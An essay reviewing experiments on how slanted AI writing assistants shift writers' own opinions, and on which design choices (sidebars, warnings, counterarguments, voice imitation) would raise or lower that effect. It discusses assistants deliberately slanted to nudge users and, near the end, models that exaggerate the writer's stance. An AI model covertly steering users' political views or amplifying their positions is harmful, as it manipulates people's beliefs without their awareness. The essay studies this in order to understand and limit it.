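The early experiments suggest that a writer who develops an AI's inline suggestion with their own reasons or examples should change their mind more than one who asks a chatbot for a whole draft and posts it. Developing a suggestion resembles improvising, whereas accepting finished text resembles reading a script aloud, because somebody else composed the arguments. The writer who posts the chatbot's draft should change their mind little more than someone who only reads it.

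King and Janis's improvisers had all read the script first, so they already had arguments to use when they began to speak. A writer who rejects the wording of an assistant's suggestion but uses its point is in much the same position. Self-persuasion could therefore affect people who never accept any of the assistant's wording, as long as they argue for its side. Those who write against a suggestion should move away from the assistant's position, because they are producing reasons to reject it.

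Accepting a suggested sentence differs from reading one aloud because the writer has to decide whether to keep it, while King and Janis's readers had no choice. Making that decision might lead the writer to think about the argument more carefully. Or the writer might check only that nothing is obviously wrong, and so come up with few new reasons.

There is some evidence that writers do more than accept an assistant's suggestions. Bhat and colleagues found that people personalise them, for instance by adding an experience of their own to a general claim. Participants in the 2023 experiment also wrote most of their sentences themselves, so they had plenty of opportunity to persuade themselves, even in posts to which the assistant contributed a good deal. But someone who adds a personal example to a claim may only be embellishing it, and may have mentioned the example anyway.

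In the first 2026 experiment, participants who read a static list of arguments and then wrote an essay without an assistant were quite similar to King and Janis's improvisers, because they had to put what they had read into their own words. They changed their views less than participants who could accept finished phrases. If improvising were the main cause, one might expect them to have changed at least as much.

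This doesn't refute the account, because King and Janis told their improvisers which side to argue for, while the people with the list could write what they liked. Some may have ignored the list or argued against it. The assistant kept presenting one side throughout the essay, and may have prompted more one-sided thinking than a list people were no longer looking at.

An assistant might also weaken self-persuasion by reducing the effort writers put into their arguments. In four studies, *Self-Generated Persuasion* found that people were more affected by their own arguments when they put more effort into them. People tried harder to convince themselves than others of positions they opposed, but harder to convince others of positions they already held. A writer who agrees with the assistant and wants to persuade others would therefore normally be well placed to strengthen their own view, but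 they may not have to try very hard if the assistant supplies the sentences.

Whole drafts remain the least certain case. The studies that gave writers complete AI-written paragraphs did not remeasure their opinions afterwards, so they can't show whether heavily editing a paragraph changes writers' minds more than approving it does. For inline suggestions, the logs show which writers developed an idea, but those writers chose to do so, and people who find an idea convincing are probably more inclined to develop it. Testing the prediction requires an experiment that randomly assigns some writers to accept or reject suggestions as they stand and others to rework each one with a reason of their own.

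### Is biased scanning only exposure?

One could object that biased scanning adds nothing to the exposure account, because in both, the person reaches the survey with mostly one-sided reasons in mind. Reading a suggestion that social media makes teenagers anxious may remind someone of a niece who stopped sleeping, so reading alone can bring up reasons from a person's own memory.

The objection is right about this kind of case. Reading can start a one-sided search of memory, so finding that people had mostly critical thoughts after using a critical assistant would not favour either account. The debating study shows that people can also become one-sided without reading anyone's arguments. The debaters had no materials, although they prepared in pairs, so some of their arguments came from a partner. The study also had no group that only read the same arguments, so it cannot show whether producing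 them has any additional effect.

Researchers could test this by showing the same slanted suggestions to two groups. People in the first group would add a supporting reason of their own after each suggestion. Each person in the second group would read the reasons written by one person in the first, without adding any, so both groups would see the same arguments. If both groups' attitudes shifted equally, exposure to the arguments would be enough to explain the shift. If the first group's attitudes shifted more, writing the reasons must have contributed to the change.

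Even if the writers shifted more than the readers, the cause could be that the writers' reasons suited them better, since the readers would be getting reasons that suited somebody else. To check this, researchers could ask all participants for their own reasons some weeks beforehand. Later, the assistant would present half of them with their own earlier reasons as suggestions, while the other half thought of reasons again. If both halves shifted equally, fit would explain the advantage of self-made arguments, and an assistant that knew its user well could have the same effect without the user writing anything. If those who thought of reasons again shifted more, the search itself would matter, as the biased scanning account predicts.

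## Design choices that would raise or lower internalisation

The developers of a writing assistant decide where its suggestions appear, how long they are and whether they sound like the writer. If reading slanted arguments is enough to change people's minds, the choices that affect how much people read matter most. If people mainly persuade themselves, how much work the assistant leaves them matters more.

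The table lists each design choice, whether it is predicted to raise or lower internalisation when the assistant is slanted, and why. The last column grades the evidence by what researchers measured. Few asked writers about their attitudes, and most examined the text or asked about psychological ownership.

| Design choice | What changes for the writer | Predicted effect on internalisation | Evidence |
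|---|---|---|---|
| Sidebar instead of inline suggestions | Suggestions interrupt less and are easier to ignore | Lower, because people read fewer (exposure) | Inferred from interviews; one related result on attitudes |
| Longer delay | More time to think of a point alone | Lower, because the search for reasons is less one-sided (biased scanning) | Inferred |
| Longer suggestions | More to read and less to compose | Higher (exposure) or lower (self-persuasion) | Ownership only |
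| Several options | A choice between versions | Lower only if the options differ in stance (exposure) | Inferred |
| Writing first, asking later | The writer's own reasons come first | Lower (biased scanning, self-perception) | Ideas and ownership only |
| Imitating the writer's voice | Suggestions sound like the writer | Higher (self-perception) | Text and ownership only |
| Marking AI-written passages | The assistant's share stays visible | Lower (self-perception) | Ownership only |
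| General warnings | The writer knows the assistant may be biased | Lower (exposure, self-perception) | Attitudes: no clear reduction |
| Counterarguments beside suggestions | The writer reads both sides | Lower (exposure, biased scanning) | Opinions in chatbot conversations, not in writing |

### Placement, delay and length

Bhat and colleagues recommend moving suggestions that could change a writer's topic or stance into a sidebar and showing them less often, so that writers can read them when they choose instead of in the middle of a thought. They based this on interviewees' comments about interruptions and did not test a sidebar. The closest evidence on attitudes comes from the first 2026 experiment, in which a list of arguments shown before writing changed people's attitudes less than suggestions at the cursor did. A sidebar stays on screen while people write, so its effect may be between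 the two.

An assistant can also comment on a text instead of supplying sentences for it. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat window with an editor that attaches the AI's comments to particular passages. Each of 22 students revised two essays with each tool. When working on grammar and style, they pasted an average of 35 words at a time with the comments and 199 with the chat. With the comments, they agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision (4.0 compared with 2.3), but they also found the work more mentally demanding (81 out of 100 compared with 52). The essays were other people's sample answers to a college admissions test, so the students were not expressing their own views.

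Nobody seems to have tested how the delay before a suggestion appears affects writers' attitudes. In the 2023 experiment and in Bhat and colleagues' interviews, suggestions typically appeared within two seconds of a pause, which is too soon to finish a difficult thought. A ten-second delay would give writers a better chance to find a reason of their own, although those who still had none might be especially willing to accept whatever was suggested.

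The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* shows suggestions only when the writer presses a button. Its designers recommend this to preserve the writer's control, but they did not compare it with automatic suggestions. It should reduce the number of suggestions writers see. However, writers would probably ask for one when they had run out of ideas, and a single suggestion can then strongly influence the direction of a post.

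Carrera and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggesting whole paragraphs improved the writing but lowered the writers' sense of ownership. Short suggestions don't necessarily keep the assistant's share of the text small. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) limited suggestions to ten words, yet participants who received no other intervention still took 36% of their essays from the AI. In the 2023 experiment, where suggestions were at least two sentences long, the figure was about 31%. The two groups were very different, however, since about half of Gao and colleagues' participants lived in India. Among those without an intervention, Indians took 51% from the AI and Americans 22%.

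The explanations predict different effects of suggestion length on beliefs. A long suggestion contains more arguments, so it should persuade more if writers are persuaded by what they read. But if people are convinced by reasons they produce themselves, a short suggestion should persuade more, because it may leave the writer to finish the argument.

Bhat and colleagues also advise offering alternatives, because a single polished sentence can feel like the default. They suggest showing how each option would change the surrounding text. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which several parallel suggestions helped people think of ideas but could also tire them with decisions. If a slanted assistant offered three options that all praised standardised testing, the writer would read three times as much in favour of testing. The writer might also feel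 more responsible for the option they picked. Alternatives would probably protect writers only if they made different arguments, and a slanted model won't produce such alternatives unless someone instructs it to.

### Keeping the writer's ideas apart from the assistant's

Naaman, senior author on the 2026 writing experiments, told Science News that he asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the idea started with him. *Timing Matters* (2025) supports this habit. People who came up with ideas alone before using a language model felt more autonomy and ownership than people who used it from the start, and their ideas were less similar to the model's.

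Writing first should also make self-perception less likely. Someone who has already noted three reasons for opposing fracking has a fairly clear idea of what they think, so they have less need to infer it from the finished post. But this protection is limited. Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had composed a paragraph of their own and still left most of the AI's paragraphs unedited. People in the second 2026 experiment had reported their attitudes weeks earlier and their attitudes still changed, although they had only answered a survey and may never have put their reasons into words.

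Imitating the writer's voice has the opposite effect because it makes the assistant's contribution harder to notice. The 176 participants in *Who Owns the Text?* wrote an email without AI, a business proposal with ordinary suggestions and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. For half of them, the assistant adapted its suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was about one point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter than for the email. Some of this drop may be due to the kind of text, since the unassisted text was always an email and people may feel closer to an email than to a proposal with or without AI help.

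The effect of imitation doesn't have this problem, because it compares people who wrote the same kinds of text. Imitation raised writers' sense of ownership by 0.43 points, even though it also raised the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points. Writers who infer their attitudes from their posts should take text in their own voice as better evidence of what they think, and they may find it harder to remember where its ideas came from. Imitation should therefore strengthen the influence of a slanted assistant, but the study did not examine attitudes.

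Other kinds of personalisation can lower ownership. In *AI Personalization Paradox*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 46 people read two opposing articles on a topic such as vaping or assisted suicide and then write an argumentative essay. The AI drew its suggestions only from highlighted passages for 24 of them, and from the full articles for the other 22. The first group highlighted more and read for longer, but then edited less, relied more on the AI and felt less ownership of the essay. The researchers conclude that this group came to highlight as a way of "feeding the AI" rather than to understand the articles.

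In *Who Owns the Text?*, the assistant was personalised to copy how participants wrote, while in Qin and colleagues' experiment it was personalised using what participants had selected. Personalising by selection might make an unslanted assistant one-sided, because a reader who highlights only the article they agree with will get back only that side's arguments.

Marking passages that came from the AI should weaken self-perception by reminding writers that they didn't write those words. In the editor used in *Who Owns the Text?*, a suggestion is grey while the writer considers it and turns black once accepted. Most editors with inline suggestions also remove the mark on acceptance, which is when it would start to be useful. Carrera and colleagues describe a system that tracked where text came from and increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by prompting them to consider what the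 AI had contributed.

That result makes the prediction less certain, since people who have looked at the marks and approved the text may feel even surer that it says what they think. Marks also cover wording better than ideas. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an editor that shows how similar the writer's text is to saved AI output, which could catch a lightly edited sentence. It would probably miss an idea the writer had fully reworded, the kind people most often mistake for their own a week later.

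### Why general warnings may fail

Warning people that the assistant was biased made no clear difference to their attitudes in the second 2026 experiment. Science News compares the warning to the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under that chatbot's answers. Such a warning gives writers very little to act on, because most slanted suggestions aren't mistakes and checking each one won't reveal what the assistant leaves out.

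Warnings have worked where people could check the AI against a right answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told participants in a simulated medical task either how accurate an AI's recommendations were or how often they were wrong. Those told how often the AI was wrong were less likely to follow its incorrect recommendations or pick up its bias. Participants who doubted the AI could look at the case again, but people deciding whether the death penalty should be illegal have nothing comparable to check.

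Writers may also fail to connect the warning with what they are doing. Naaman said in Waldron's 2023 article, "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded." Someone who expects persuasion to look like an advertisement or an argument with an opponent won't recognise it when the AI completes their sentence.

The warning may have made writers trust the assistant less, as intended, and still left their attitudes unchanged. A writer who trusts the assistant less has still spent several minutes reading arguments for testing, and the warning gave them no arguments against it. If their survey answer depends on which reasons come to mind, it will lean the same way as it would have without the warning. Biased scanning therefore fits the warning's failure better than self-perception does.

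Explaining how the assistant works may not help either. Rismani and colleagues had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling and grammar errors. Some watched a video on how to use it, and others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more errors. The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. The difference was in the opposite direction in their eight-person pilot study, so the result needs repeating.

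A more concrete message may work better. Gao and colleagues showed some participants a chart of an AI's "values", such as how important it rated family, religion and work, based on GPT-4o's answers to questions from an international survey. The AI's share of the text was 24% among the 39 people who saw the chart before doing anything else, and 36% among the 40 who did not see it. Two other versions of the chart, shown after people had answered the same questions about themselves, did not clearly reduce the AI's share.

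The researchers seem to have counted each person's two essays as separate observations, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The participants also wrote mainly about subjects such as their favourite food, and nobody tested whether the chart protected their opinions. Accepting less of the AI's text may not be enough to protect them, because attitudes in the 2026 experiment reportedly shifted even among people who accepted none of it.

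Williams-Ceci, lead author on the 2026 writing experiments, told Dolan that people may need to see a warning "in the moment, alongside the biased suggestions". With such a warning, they would at least know which sentence to be careful about. But the pop-ups that Röttger and colleagues tested appeared just before each decision and made no clear difference, which suggests that timing isn't the whole problem.

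The content of the warning probably matters as much. Röttger and colleagues' message described what AI "tends to" do and did not mention the paragraph on the screen. A label beside an inline suggestion could be more specific, for example "This argues for standardised testing, like the last six suggestions." That would show writers the overall slant, which they can't see by judging one sentence at a time. Nobody appears to have tested such a label. Writers might soon learn to ignore it, and a company that had slanted its assistant on purpose would have no reason to add one.

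### Showing the other side

Showing a counterargument beside each suggestion would give writers the opposing reasons that a warning leaves out. For example, if a writer reads that tests help colleges compare applicants, and next to it that scores partly reflect family income, they should have reasons on both sides by the time they take the survey. The exposure account and biased scanning therefore both predict a smaller shift in belief. Self-perception predicts a smaller shift only if the finished post also becomes more balanced.

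The available evidence comes from conversations. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave both sides. The researchers judged from the conversation logs that 59% of people whose chatbot disagreed had changed their opinion, compared with 33% of those whose chatbot agreed and 31% of those who heard both sides. The difference between the disagreeing and both-sides groups was statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 30 people.

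These figures describe what people said to the chatbot, and some may have conceded a point just to be polite. Even a balanced partner has an influence, since nearly a third of its users changed their minds. That isn't necessarily bad, because people who change their minds after reading good arguments on both sides have at least had a chance to compare them.

Counterarguments would be awkward to fit into an inline assistant, because two opposing sentences at the cursor would double the reading and the writer could hardly insert both. They would be easier to display in a sidebar, but also easier to ignore. Giving both sides equal space would mislead people on questions where the evidence clearly favours one side, such as whether genetically modified food is safe to eat.

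### The tension over ownership

Many designers treat a loss of ownership as a sign that an assistant is taking over and recommend features that make writers do more. Lou and colleagues argue that the extra effort their comments required was worthwhile because it kept writers engaged. They also cite a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people who wrote longer prompts for an AI felt more ownership of the resulting stories and reported thinking about them more deeply. The benefit levelled off when the prompt was nearly as long as the story.

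If people are convinced by arguments they produce themselves, the same features could make a slanted assistant more effective. One of Lou and colleagues' students liked the comments because "it suggests what to do—it doesn't tell you what to write." If a slanted assistant commented "Add a point about how tests reward hard work," the writer would have to think of the point, find an example and put it into words. This is much like what people did in early experiments when they improvised a talk, and they changed their minds more than those who read one aloud. The writer would also feel, quite reasonably, that the paragraph was their own.

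Asking writers to justify their decisions may lead fewer of them to accept bad suggestions but increase internalisation among those who still do. In Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec's experiment, having to write down a reason cut students' acceptance of bad suggestions from 65% to 41%, but those who still accepted one had also produced a reason for it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people who explained a false answer presented as their own shifted their views about 1.5 times as far as those who only confirmed one, and about 1.9 times as far a week later.

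If the same ratios applied to slanted suggestions, the two effects would roughly cancel out at first. Suppose accepting one suggestion without explaining it has an effect of one unit. Out of 100 suggestions, writers who didn't have to give reasons would accept 65, for a total of 65 units. Writers who had to give reasons would accept 41, for a total of about 41 × 1.5 = 62. With the ratio from a week later, their total would be about 41 × 1.9 = 78. These figures combine unrelated studies, and the people who accepted an answer after explaining it may already have been easier to persuade. But the figures show that a feature can make writers considerably more selective without making them any less influenced.

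The timing of a writer's effort and the side it supports probably both matter for internalisation. When people list their own ideas first or write a long prompt, they are developing reasons they already have, which should protect them even from a slanted assistant. When they respond to a slanted comment, add an example to a suggested claim or justify accepting it, they are developing the assistant's case. Either kind of effort may raise an overall ownership score, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

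People who already agree with the assistant may change their beliefs less. *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025) compared arguing for one's own side with arguing for the opposite one. People who argued for the opposite side changed their stance by 0.91 points, while those who argued for their own changed by 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. This suggests that doing more of the work themselves should deepen a slanted assistant's influence mainly on people it has led away from their own view. People near the middle are the most likely to be led away, because they can accept many of the assistant's points without feeling that they have changed sides.

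None of these studies of ownership shows whether the features changed what people believed about an issue, so for now it seems unwise to treat a higher ownership score as proof that the assistant hasn't influenced a writer's opinions. The conflict largely disappears if the assistant isn't slanted, because there is then no imposed case for the writer's effort to strengthen.

### Whether the model takes a side

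A model can volunteer a stance, support whatever stance the writer has, or offer both sides. Developers have mostly concentrated on preventing the first. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic gives its model Claude standing instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms. Anthropic also wants Claude to pass the "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view so well that its supporters would recognise it as their own. Anthropic's stated aim in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) is for people to receive comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on political topics.

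In 2025, Anthropic tested its own Claude and other companies' models for political even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer models may score differently. The high scores suggest that most ordinary models are far less slanted than the assistants in the writing experiments, but they may still lean in ways that a test of political balance could easily miss. For example, Gao and colleagues cite research showing that models' writing suggestions tend to reflect Western values.

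Even-handedness also means something different for a writing assistant than for a chatbot that answers questions. A model that writes equally good essays for and against standardised testing treats both camps fairly, but each writer sees only the essay they asked for and may spend the session reading arguments for one side.

OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, explicitly allow this. An earlier version, whose rules thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, told the model to assume an objective point of view but also to present perspectives from any point on the opinion spectrum. Users could change both defaults, and OpenAI explains that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. A company that builds a writing tool on the model counts as a developer, so it could presumably replace the objective point of view with its own. The earlier version forbade helping with "the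 targeted manipulation of political views", but whether that covers an assistant that nudges all its users the same way depends on what "targeted" means.

Models tend to exaggerate a writer's existing stance when they support it, so this design choice is less safe than it sounds. Röttger and colleagues tried to prevent the exaggeration by adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position. The AI versions still made writers seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 without the instruction, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests that a written guideline may not change what a model does.

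The researchers trace the exaggeration to training, in which developers reward models for answers that people rate highly. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find them more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). Training that makes a model sound more confident and clear may therefore also make it more extreme. According to the news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI has built an evaluation that checks for a related fault, amplifying users' emotional political language. The evaluation also checks for one-sided coverage and for answers in which ChatGPT acts as if it had political opinions.

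Exaggeration could affect the writer's beliefs as well as the reader's impression. In Röttger and colleagues' last experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than the same writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, but there was no clear advantage where it had changed them little. Writers also read these paragraphs before approving them. If the text persuades them as it persuades other readers, a model that always supports its users could leave them somewhat more convinced of what they already thought.

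An assistant that always offered both sides would avoid this, but it would be less useful to people who have good reasons to argue for one. Someone drafting a campaign leaflet or a complaint to their landlord wants help making their case, and would probably switch to another tool if the assistant kept adding the other side's arguments.
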